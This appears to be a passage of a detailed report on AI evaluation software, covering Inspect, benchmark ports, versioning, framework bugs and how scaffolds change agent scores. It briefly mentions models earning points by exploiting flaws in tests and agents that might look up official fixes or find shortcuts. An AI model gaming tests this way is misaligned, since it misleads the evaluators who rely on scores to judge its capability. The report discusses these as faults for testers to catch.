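These listings are weak evidence about what the developers do themselves. Anyone can port a public benchmark, and the Inspect Evals page doesn't list who ported Google DeepMind's tasks. A developer may still use internal software to produce the score in its report.

A developer can also help outside testers without adopting their framework. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, supplied a prompt that CAISI used for its mathematics benchmarks. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

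### Harbor and the packages that connect frameworks

Open-source alternatives to Inspect include two older frameworks, EleutherAI's and Stanford's HELM, as well as Singapore's Moonshot toolkit. For agent tests, the most important alternative is Harbor, a framework whose benchmarks include Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Pro, which tests long software-engineering tasks.

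The Inspect Harbor package runs these tasks in Inspect, so nobody has to rewrite them one at a time. It has greatly widened the choice of benchmarks. Most of the coding benchmarks in AISI's catalogue come through Inspect Harbor, and a minority come from Inspect Evals.

But the catalogue now contains several benchmarks twice, and the two versions can differ. The Inspect Evals version of DS-1000, a set of a thousand data-science problems, has the model write an answer directly, while the Inspect Harbor version has an agent work on the problem. SWE-Lancer has 460 samples in Inspect Evals and 463 in the fullest Harbor version, which testers can also run as two separate parts. SWE-bench Pro has two Harbor versions, each with 731 tasks. One blocks the agent's access to GitHub and the history of the code, where it might find the official fix, but the description of the other mentions no such protection.

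A report that lists only "SWE-bench Pro, run in Inspect" could therefore refer to either version. Testers should publish the full task name, such as `inspect_harbor/cais_swebenchpro`, with the score to show which version they ran.

Other companies have built on Inspect. UK AISI keeps a gallery of add-on packages, which includes OpenBench, a set of more than 30 benchmarks from Groq, a company that runs models for customers. It also includes Hugging Face's Evaljobs, which runs tests on Hugging Face's computers and publishes the results with the code.

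### Who keeps the software working

The main packages have different maintainers:

| Software | What it does | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs, scores and logs evaluations | AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals | Supplies ready-made benchmarks | Generality Labs |
| Inspect Harbor | Runs Harbor's benchmarks in Inspect | Meridian Labs |
| Inspect SWE | Runs Claude Code and Codex CLI in Inspect | Meridian Labs |
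| Petri | Looks for misaligned behaviour | Meridian Labs, formerly Anthropic |
| Inspect Cyber | Helps testers write hacking evaluations | AISI |

Allaire, who created Inspect and led its development at AISI, is now a founder of Meridian Labs. The core software therefore depends on these two organisations, and both have relied a good deal on Allaire's work.

Many other people have contributed code. UK AISI counted over 50 contributors in November 2024, including staff of other institutes and AI companies, and there were more than 240 by June 2026. These totals don't measure how much each person did. Anthony Duong, an independent software engineer, had 56 changes accepted across four Inspect packages in seven months. He wrote Inspect's score-editing feature, and Meridian Labs based Inspect Harbor on his work. He had received two grants of $10,000, but he worked unpaid for five of the seven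 months.

Inspect Evals has also had funding problems. AISI began paying Arcadia Impact to manage the collection in January 2025, and by September Arcadia valued its work at about £110,000. Arcadia then asked for funding to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but the new three-month contract, worth £53,000, paid for 1.2. Arcadia estimated that this gave it at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond promptly to bug reports and code contributions.

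Arcadia raised the further $50,000 it asked for on Manifund, a website for funding projects. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave $10,000 but thought a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions. I think he was right, given how many organisations were relying on the collection for safety tests. Even that much would have been tiny compared with what AI developers spend.

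The shortage affected the quality of the benchmarks. Arcadia had interviewed more than a dozen evaluation researchers and engineers, including people at Apollo, AISI and Epoch AI, and had received detailed comments from six AISI and two CAISI staff. Some users didn't trust the benchmarks and repeated the quality checks themselves, which is the duplicated work that a shared collection should prevent. They had found badly configured tools and models that gained points by exploiting flaws in a test without anyone noticing. A new version of a Hugging Face package stopped some evaluations from running. Other software updates could change how a test worked without producing an error, which is worse for anyone trying to reproduce an old score.

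Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals, a collection that has grown from about 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 200. The project accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to the page for its 23 November release (UK AISI, *Inspect Evals*, 2026). Others can report faults and upload Inspect logs that show them. People can also add their own evaluations to a public register while keeping the code elsewhere.

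The drawback of this policy is that an outsider who finds and fixes a scoring bug can't submit the correction and has to wait for an approved contributor to deal with it. But reviewing code takes scarce staff time, and a log is better evidence of a fault than a verbal complaint. The restriction seems reasonable to me as long as the maintainers act on the reports quickly.

The November release of Inspect Evals requires Inspect version 0.3.285 or newer. Two testers who install that release a month apart may therefore get different versions of Inspect.

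Large agent tests also need a lot of equipment and software around Inspect. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes how the institute built its own. It has five parts. Evaluate covers the testing framework. Isolate explains how to contain agents, with stronger barriers for more dangerous work. Connect covers linking to model providers in a way that lets an organisation audit its researchers' requests and control costs. Run describes the researchers' own computers, data and working environment, and Scale covers the supercomputers needed to host the largest downloadable models.

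An organisation can adopt one part of the Playbook or use all of it as a plan for "building their own AISI". The Playbook links to AISI's public code, but AISI has released only parts of its system. A new institute that follows the Playbook could set up sandboxes and model servers much like AISI's. That should remove some of the differences that a log identifies only by name, though the institute would still have to check the details.

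### What the open licence protects

According to VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a teaching page, Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If AISI stopped supporting it or Meridian Labs closed, CAISI or METR could maintain their own copy. Nobody could withdraw the version that produced an old score. This is an advantage over commercial software for a government that doesn't want its safety testing to depend on another country's budget.

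Inspect's open-source licence doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain the software. It needs frequent updates because bugs keep turning up and model providers keep changing their services. An unmaintained copy would soon have trouble running new models. Several organisations could each maintain their own copy, but the copies would diverge, and testers would again be comparing scores from different software.

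Evaluators who use the same software can also be misled by the same bugs. Before Inspect's October fix to the two scorers that wrongly gave full marks, a developer, AISI and CAISI could all have run an affected test, got the same inflated score and taken their agreement as confirmation. To catch such an error, at least one of them would have to read the transcripts or write its own scorer.

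## Does a benchmark rebuilt in a shared framework give the same scores?

Most benchmarks in Inspect Evals were first implemented elsewhere. A volunteer read the original paper, rewrote the test for Inspect and ran a few models to see whether the scores matched. The new scores are often within a few percentage points of the originals, but some differ by ten points or more. Readers can't tell from the benchmark's name alone how closely the two versions match.

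### How a benchmark gets into the collection

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they ran the collection in its first eight months. They organised volunteers into five-week groups of five to ten engineers, each under a project manager. A volunteer first wrote a plan covering what the benchmark measures, how it scores answers and how to check the port. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, to catch misunderstandings of the original paper early.

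The volunteer then wrote the port, along with automatic tests for any custom tools and scoring code. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's ports on part of the data. Somebody also read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a human could finish the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model score poorly. Reading the logs could reveal models that earned points by exploiting a flaw in the test, too.

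Finally, the contributors ran leading models on the port and compared the results with those of the original code. If the scores differed by more than 5%, they had to find out why. Abbas and colleagues report that such deviations are fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't publish their exact settings, such as the temperature or the provider's endpoint (the service they called). A volunteer then has to guess the settings, and a guess that brings the score within 5% may still be wrong.

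The maintainers asked contributors to run this check on the whole dataset where they could, but because of cost, contributors often ran only a random sample, up to $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare cases that matter. In agent benchmarks, which tend to have few and varied tasks, the model may fail every task in the sample. A score of zero would then be consistent with a low score in the paper even if the port were broken, so the maintainers required contributors to read the logs for obvious faults.

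Inspect Evals later added requirements for new ports. Under its *Evaluation Checklist*, each port needed a report on whether the test measured what its name implied, an analysis of transcripts from each model tested, and an evaluation report with the results. The maintainers recommended AI coding agents for much of this work, but a maintainer still reviewed the code. In its *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, Inspect Evals also asked contributors to compare their scores with the original ones in a table and to list any departures from the paper's method.

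Since 8 May 2026, contributors have been able to add new benchmarks to Inspect Evals only through its public register, which lists code kept elsewhere. The maintainers explain in *About the Register* that they could no longer maintain quality and compatibility in one package. Fully checking every port took too much work, and the software versions that kept one benchmark stable could conflict with those another needed.

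The register has four requirements, including using Inspect and fixing the versions of outside data and other files, but it doesn't require a port to match the original paper's scores. The project runs some quality checks, but most only inform users and don't block a listing. The maintainers have also stopped enforcing their older quality standards, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, though they still offer them for self-review. Each entry points to an exact commit of the author's code, so a second tester can easily run the same port. But the tester may have less evidence than before that the port gives the same scores as the original.

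### Ported scores beside the original ones

Two ports have evaluation reports that allow a direct comparison. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that are very hard to answer without searching the web. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp* gives the port's results for two models. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria written by physicians, such as seven points for explaining how to monitor blood sugar or minus eight for inventing clinical facts. A grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of available points earned. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* gives the port's results.

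| Benchmark | Model | Original | Port | Samples in the port's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, no browsing | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1,266 |
| BrowseComp, with browsing | GPT-4o | 1.9% | 2.5% | 276 |
| BrowseComp | o1 | 9.9% | 10% | 100 |
| HealthBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% | 5,000 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 32% | 32% | 5,000 |
| HealthBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 38.7% | 250 |
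| HealthBench | o1 | 42% | 39.8% | 250 |
| HealthBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 46.6% | 250 |
| HealthBench | o3 | 60% | 50.5% | 250 |
| HealthBench Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 20.5% | 250 |
| HealthBench Hard | o1 | 8% | 18.0% | 250 |
| HealthBench Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 24.3% | 250 |

Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether their 5% tolerance means five percentage points or 5% of the original score. Six of these twelve results are within five points of the original score, but only two (o1 on BrowseComp and GPT-4o on HealthBench) are within 5% of it.

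The close match on BrowseComp is weak evidence that the rebuilt benchmark gives the same scores. The contributor ran o1 on only the first 100 questions, because a full run would have cost an estimated $350–400. o1 answered ten correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%. GPT-4o gets almost every question wrong in both versions, but it could also have scored near zero on a port with serious faults.

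BrowseComp also measures calibration error, which is the difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The port's calibration errors differed from the original's by 2 to 17 points. The largest difference was for o1, which scored 65% in the original and 48% in the port. A tester who compared only accuracy would have missed these differences and concluded that the port was faithful. The original paper gives no formula for calibration error, so the contributor used a common one.

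Several of the HealthBench gaps are too large to be chance. The port's score for o3 is 9.5 points below the original, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score) of 2.1 points. The gaps also follow a pattern, with low scores rising, high scores falling, and scores in between changing little. On HealthBench Consensus, a part of the benchmark with criteria that physicians strongly agree on, three models had error rates of 8–12% in the original and 19–22% in the port.

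A grading model that made more random mistakes would have this effect, since it would give some points to bad answers and withhold some from good ones. The port uses GPT-4o-mini as its grader, which the port's maintainers call outdated. They compared it with two other models on how well each agreed with physicians, found no significant difference and kept it. But if all three make about as many mistakes, this comparison wouldn't reveal the problem. At least one of the tested models had also changed, because the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available and the testers used a later one.

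A developer that used the original code and an institute that used the port could therefore report o1 scores on HealthBench Hard ten points apart, even if both ran their version correctly. The port is more useful for comparing models, as long as every score comes from the port. Even then, it may understate real differences. On 250 ordinary HealthBench conversations, the best and worst of the four models tested are 25 points apart in the original and 12 in the port.

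By default, some ports also run an easier or stranger test than their names suggest. The standard command for BrowseComp runs the model without browsing, and the tester has to turn browsing on. CORE-Bench is meant to have an agent reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code, but at the port's default "easy" level, the agent receives the results and only has to find the answers in them. Under Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, settings needed to match a paper shouldn't complicate the default run without a strong reason. This makes the ports easier to use, but testers who want to check a published score have to look up which settings to change.

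The CORE-Bench port also gives lower scores than the original paper, as its maintainers acknowledge in Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*. They don't publish the port's scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The port uses Inspect's basic agent, while the original used one called AutoGPT. The original stopped an agent after $4 of model use per task, whereas the port sets no spending limit but stops after 30 messages. The port also ignores missing punctuation at the end of an answer, which the original would have marked wrong. This probably makes the test a better measure of the agent's work, but it makes the score less comparable with the paper's.

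### One contributor's experience with scBench

Agent benchmarks are especially hard to port because the scaffold affects what the model can do. The contributor who ported scBench, in which agents analyse data about individual cells, has described the problems in detail. This is one person's account and covers only the 30 of scBench's 394 tasks that are public.

scBench has no grading model. A program compares a file written by the agent with a reference answer, so the contributor could copy the scoring rules fairly exactly. Small details still mattered, such as whether the text "6420" counts as the number 6420 and whether the capital letters in a gene's name have to match. The contributor rewrote five types of scorer and added tests for each.

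Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 of the 30 tasks in the original harness and 9 in Inspect. The contributor attributes the difference mainly to the Inspect agent, which had separate tools for shell commands and Python. Each Python call started afresh, so data loaded in one step was gone in the next. The model then failed with errors unrelated to its knowledge of biology. In the original harness, agents usually wrote a whole script and ran it at once, which avoided this problem.

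The port also allowed about half as many steps. It had a limit of 100 messages in total, while the original allowed 100 steps, each with a reply from the model and the result of its commands. The lower limit probably mattered little for Sonnet, which averaged about three replies per task in the original harness. The port cut tool output at 16 kilobytes, while the original kept about a megabyte. However, the first Inspect prompt gave the model an unfair advantage because it identified the field as biology and listed useful software.

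When the contributor ran the original agent inside Inspect, the scores moved closer together, but the account doesn't include the new figures. A gap of six tasks out of 30 could also be partly due to chance. The errors in the logs are better evidence that the port had made the test harder.

The contributor also tried accepting answers from the chat when the agent hadn't written the required file. This raised pass rates by about ten percent, but the contributor dropped the idea because the original benchmark gives no credit for such answers. Both sets of results include a Gemini score of 36.7%, but one is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other is for Gemini 3 Pro, so the matching scores don't show that the two versions agree.

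### Task versions and the MLE-bench example

A port that matches the original benchmark may later change. Since February 2026, every task in Inspect Evals has had a version such as 3-A. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the maintainers raise the number when a change, such as a corrected scoring bug, a new prompt or a change to the dataset, could make new results incomparable with old ones for the same model. They change the letter when users have to call the task differently, for instance because the setting `max_toks` has been renamed `max_tokens`. Scores from 3-A are therefore comparable with scores from 3-B, but may not be comparable with scores from 4-A.

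A small update to the package that contains all the tasks can change scores, because Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a correction to a scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of package update. Testers therefore need to compare the task version instead of the package version. Inspect records the task version in the log as `task_version`.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the problem with an example based on MLE-bench, in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The scores in the example are illustrative. A tester runs GPT-4o on version 3-A, and 90.9% of its competition entries are valid. The tester then updates the package and runs GPT-5, which gets 95.5%. But the update has replaced version 3-A with 4-B, which raises the time limit for each sample to six minutes. GPT-5 may have done better because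 it is a better model or because it had more time.

The tester can rerun GPT-4o on version 4. In the example, it scores 92.0%, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. But the tester has to pay to rerun every older model in the comparison, which is expensive for agent benchmarks. Some reruns may also be impossible, since providers withdraw old models.

Alternatively, the tester can freeze the test by installing the old version and running GPT-5 on it. GPT-5 then gets 94.0%, compared with GPT-4o's original 90.9%. This takes only one new run, but the tester must use the old version for every later model. That version keeps any faults the maintainers have since fixed, and its shorter time limit may understate what newer models can do. Freezing makes sense for a tester with a long record of sound results, but if the old version had a serious scoring bug, rerunning the older models is worth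 the expense.

An old version can also be hard to find if it isn't available as a package. The tester then has to search the project's history for the commit just before the version changed, as Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains. Even when the old code is available, the data may not be. The maintainers created MLE-bench version 3-A because one Kaggle competition had become unavailable. Inspect Evals still lists MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, although its dataset went offline after a copyright notice.

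Even if the versions matched, the MLE-bench example wouldn't show that GPT-5 is better. The standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, and the maintainers advise treating gaps of less than about two standard errors as noise. The same caution applies to the results in their guide to running old versions, where GPT-4o wins medals in 18.2% of competitions on version 3-A and 31.8% on 4-B. They attribute the increase to the longer time limit, which is plausible, but the standard errors are 8.2 and 9.9 points, so it could easily be chance.

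The guide also describes results with the same `task_version` as comparable, which is too strong. The number covers only changes to the task, so two testers on version 4 can still use different scaffolds, model settings or releases of Inspect.

### Faults in 57 evaluation frameworks

Problems like these are common well beyond Inspect Evals. Zhao and colleagues selected 57 open-source evaluation frameworks with at least 500 stars on GitHub and activity in the past year. They collected 19,638 issues, which are public posts where users report bugs, request features or ask for help. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. They then adjusted a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 until it closely agreed with their labels, and used it to sort the rest. After they removed posts that weren't about running evaluations, 16,560 remained.

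The largest share, 41.4%, came from the stage where users connect the framework to models, datasets and graders. Logins fail, providers change their services, and datasets move or change format. Across all stages, the most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and a failure to check for invalid inputs or results (17.2%).

Scoring errors, in which the software runs normally but calculates the wrong result, accounted for 8.3% of the issues, or about 1,370. They probably make up a larger share of the faults that exist, because a user whose run crashes has a reason to report it, while a wrong score can look just like a right one. The researchers also counted every issue equally, whether it was a request for a new chart or a bug that corrupts a leaderboard, so their figures are a better guide to what takes up maintainers' time than to what threatens the results.

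They also found that only 13 of the 57 frameworks (22.8%) could quantify the uncertainty of a score, and only five could alert users when a score dropped between runs. Inspect can report a standard error next to each score. Without one, a user who gets 67% from a rebuilt benchmark and sees 70% in the original paper has to work out separately whether the difference could be due to chance.

### Does sharing code spread errors?

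Abbas and colleagues warn that a shared collection could become a single point of failure, because an error in one port would reach everyone who installs it.

Supporters of shared code can reply that more users will find a bug sooner, and that one fix then helps them all. Zhao and colleagues give supporting examples. EleutherAI's framework gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect marks on every summarisation task in LongBench, a benchmark of long documents, because of a bug in the code that measured how closely a summary matched the reference. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published ones. Another user found that a measure in Hugging Face's Evaluate library of how well a model outlines objects in images ignored everything the model had marked by mistake. The scores had looked plausible until that user checked them against another implementation.

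In both cases, the user had an independent result to compare with. Without one, even many more users of the same code might not have found either bug. People noticed LLaMA's strange MMLU scores in 2023 in the same way. If everybody relied on a single port and nobody kept the original code working, errors of a few points could go unnoticed for years.

Other bugs in EleutherAI's framework have caused large, silent errors. Its code for BBQ, a test of social bias, relied on the answers meaning "unknown" always being in the same places in a list. On a dataset with a different mix of answers, the code misclassified more than 8,000 of them without an error message. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% with one of the framework's methods for running downloaded models and 7.0% with another.

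Inspect Evals has had serious faults as well. In December 2025 its maintainers corrected the CORE-Bench port, in which the agent's sandbox had no internet access. On the hard level, agents have to install the software that each paper's code needs, so the lack of access could have made tasks impossible whatever the model's ability. The port also looked in the wrong place for scripts it was supposed to delete, which may have left some agents a shortcut. Its scorer now rounds answers to the same precision as the reference. These faults could have moved scores in either direction. The maintainers raised the version number but published no scores from before and after the corrections, so anyone with an old CORE-Bench result has to rerun the test to learn how much it was affected.

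Shared ports are still the better default, because a private port is just as likely to contain bugs and fewer people will look for them. But for any benchmark that informs an important safety decision, somebody should maintain a second implementation. Zhao and colleagues recommend running independently written scorers on the same outputs before releasing a new scorer. They also suggest simple automatic checks, such as confirming that a perfect answer never lowers a score. If the scorer doesn't use a grading model, both methods cost far less than another run of the benchmark, because they can use saved answers.

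## How much does a score depend on the software around the model?

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has an agent fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but otherwise the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in library and stay well below the memory limit. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the memory setting determines which approach succeeds.

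Other parts of the harness can have similar effects. The prompt specifies what counts as an answer. The tool definitions determine whether the model can change one line of a file or must rewrite the whole file. The control loop determines whether the model sees its errors and gets another attempt. A token budget or timeout can cut off a model partway through a correct solution. An agent with internet access can download tools, read documentation, and sometimes look up the answer.

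Measured effects range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, so it matters when they are large.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR reports its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used to run these tests in Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023. In January 2026 it published new estimates made in Inspect. To check the effect of the switch, it ran five models on its old tasks in both frameworks. The table gives the time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

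| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The heavy overlap between the intervals is weak evidence of whether the frameworks differ, because much of each interval's width reflects uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the suite, and both frameworks ran the same tasks. METR therefore also used a paired test. For each model, it took the difference between the Vivaria and Inspect scores on every task and checked whether the average difference was further from zero than chance would explain. Taking differences cancels out a task's difficulty, since a hard task is hard in both frameworks.

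GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third, a larger change than o3's. This is possible because success on a few of the longer tasks can change a time horizon considerably without changing the average score much. If the frameworks were equivalent, five such tests would rarely produce two significant results. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that they had for some reason performed slightly better with Vivaria's.

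METR then ran the same kind of test for each task across the models. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mostly to GPT-4o and o3. Only three of the 170 tasks differed significantly, which could easily happen by chance. METR also examined the tasks with the largest gaps and found no systematic cause.

The two harnesses in this comparison differed in more than their framework. In Vivaria, METR mainly used scaffolds called Triframe and Modular. In Inspect, it mainly uses Triframe and ReAct, a simple loop much like Modular. GPT-4o and o3's advantage in Vivaria could come from a few lines of prompt that METR could copy into Inspect.

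These results are fairly encouraging for an outside tester. METR moved its tests into different software and got time horizons within about a third of the old ones. A gap that size still matters for a trend, though, because METR's new estimates show time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a 34% difference equals about eight weeks of progress.

### The tasks changed at the same time

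METR's January update also expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the tasks that METR revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

METR's published time horizon for o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121. A reader who knew only that METR had switched to Inspect might credit the new framework with the increase, although on the old tasks o3 did worse in Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both frameworks, so the two changes can be seen separately:

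| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

On the new tasks, the frameworks agree to within three minutes for every model. The increase for o3 came from the tasks.

It's less clear why o3's advantage in Vivaria disappeared. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, so a general advantage should have remained, though smaller. Perhaps Vivaria's prompts helped most on the faulty tasks that METR later fixed or removed, or perhaps the original gap was partly luck.

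The change of tasks also raised METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Older models' time horizons fell and some recent ones rose, including GPT-5's, from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the new software. Two of the estimates on the new tasks, for o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, still come from Vivaria, because OpenAI retired those models before METR could run them in Inspect.

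### Claude Code and Codex in METR's tests

In February 2026 a METR researcher used the new tasks to test whether METR's general scaffolds understate what models can do. People sometimes argue that they must, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and for GPT-5 with Triframe. The researcher reran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, using the versions in Inspect SWE.

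These scaffolds work quite differently. ReAct lets the model take an action, shows it the result, and repeats. Triframe calls the model several times before each action, once for advice and the other times to propose actions or rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better file-editing tool and much longer prompts. Claude Code also has long prompts, and it can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps.

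The researcher compared scaffolds using a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the tasks and runs at random and recalculates the time horizons. If one scaffold were clearly better, it would have the longer time horizon in nearly every redraw. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

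The researcher also looked for problems that could have hidden an advantage. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code was still improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the test with a limit of 32 million. The time horizon barely changed.

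METR's comparison leaves some doubt about whether the commercial agents have an advantage. METR didn't use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, and a prompt that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have helped. The confidence intervals on METR's time horizons are wide, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage. The bar was also fairly high, because each commercial agent had to beat the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. METR's preliminary results suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

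The transcripts suggest why commercial agents might not help here. Developers built these agents mainly for people who check in on the work and answer questions. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 with Codex offered to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes completed its plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### A new scaffold nearly doubles a score

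Two months earlier, the same combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code had produced a very different result on the hard level of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers. On Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models on agent benchmarks with standard scaffolds, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that the model did far better with Claude Code. The team checked his results for three days and confirmed a score of 78% (*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, 2025).

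Carlini had also found grading errors. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks that the automatic scorer had wrongly failed and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online, which raised the score again, to 95%. Of the 53 points gained, 36 came from the scaffold and 17 from the grading. The grading errors had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

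The HAL team also ran three older Claude models with both scaffolds. These are the scores before the grading corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of about 16 tasks is much too large to be explained that way.

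The team wasn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The second explanation fits better with METR's result. If Opus 4.5 owed its score mainly to special training with Claude Code, it should probably have done better with Claude Code than with ReAct in METR's tests too. ReAct is a very simple loop, so it may have interfered less with the model. But the two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

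As with the scBench port, a tester who sees a surprisingly low score can check the transcripts for errors caused by the scaffold before attributing the score to the model.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

One might expect a strong model to cope with a poor scaffold. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea and came to different conclusions.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used Inspect to compare three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model takes the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn, and in the third, it writes a full plan before doing anything else. Starace ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, and published his predictions before collecting the data.

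On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points, the largest in the study, contrary to his prediction that the strongest models would be the least affected. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

A software defect interrupted many of Opus's runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace got the 28-point gap by leaving those runs out. When he counted them as failures, the gap was 14 points. ReAct also kept the web browser from the Inspect Evals version of GAIA, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in web searching, and it might be much smaller if ReAct had the search tool. Starace also turned the models' reasoning off to save money, and a planning step may help more when a model can't reason before it acts.

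Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had models look for security flaws in the code of a real product. They compared a minimal prompt with a carefully written one that came with a map of how the program's functions call each other. They scored each model by the flaws it found, giving serious ones more weight. The careful prompt and the map raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, a small model, by 86%. GLM-5.1 gained 36%, Composer 2.5 gained 20%, and GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained 2%, which is within the variation between runs.

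The apparent steady decline with capability rests on only four models from four developers. GPT-5.5 also had the smallest gaps in Starace's study, so it may just be unusually robust. The two studies also changed different things. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the models extra information, which a strong model can often work out from the code. Starace changed how the model had to work and, in part, which tools it had, and even a strong model can't use a tool it lacks.

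Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* supports the usual expectation that the software around a model affects its score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. Older models could gain even more. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

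### Prompts, punctuation and providers

A question-answering test has no tools or loop, but its format can still greatly affect scores, as it did with MMLU in 2023. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested a smaller change than the differences between the MMLU programs. Their prompts included a few solved examples before the real question, and they varied only the character that separated the examples, trying 30 options such as a comma or a hash sign.

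Changing the separator character moved MMLU scores by up to 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character chosen. A version of Llama almost nine times larger was no more robust. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark.

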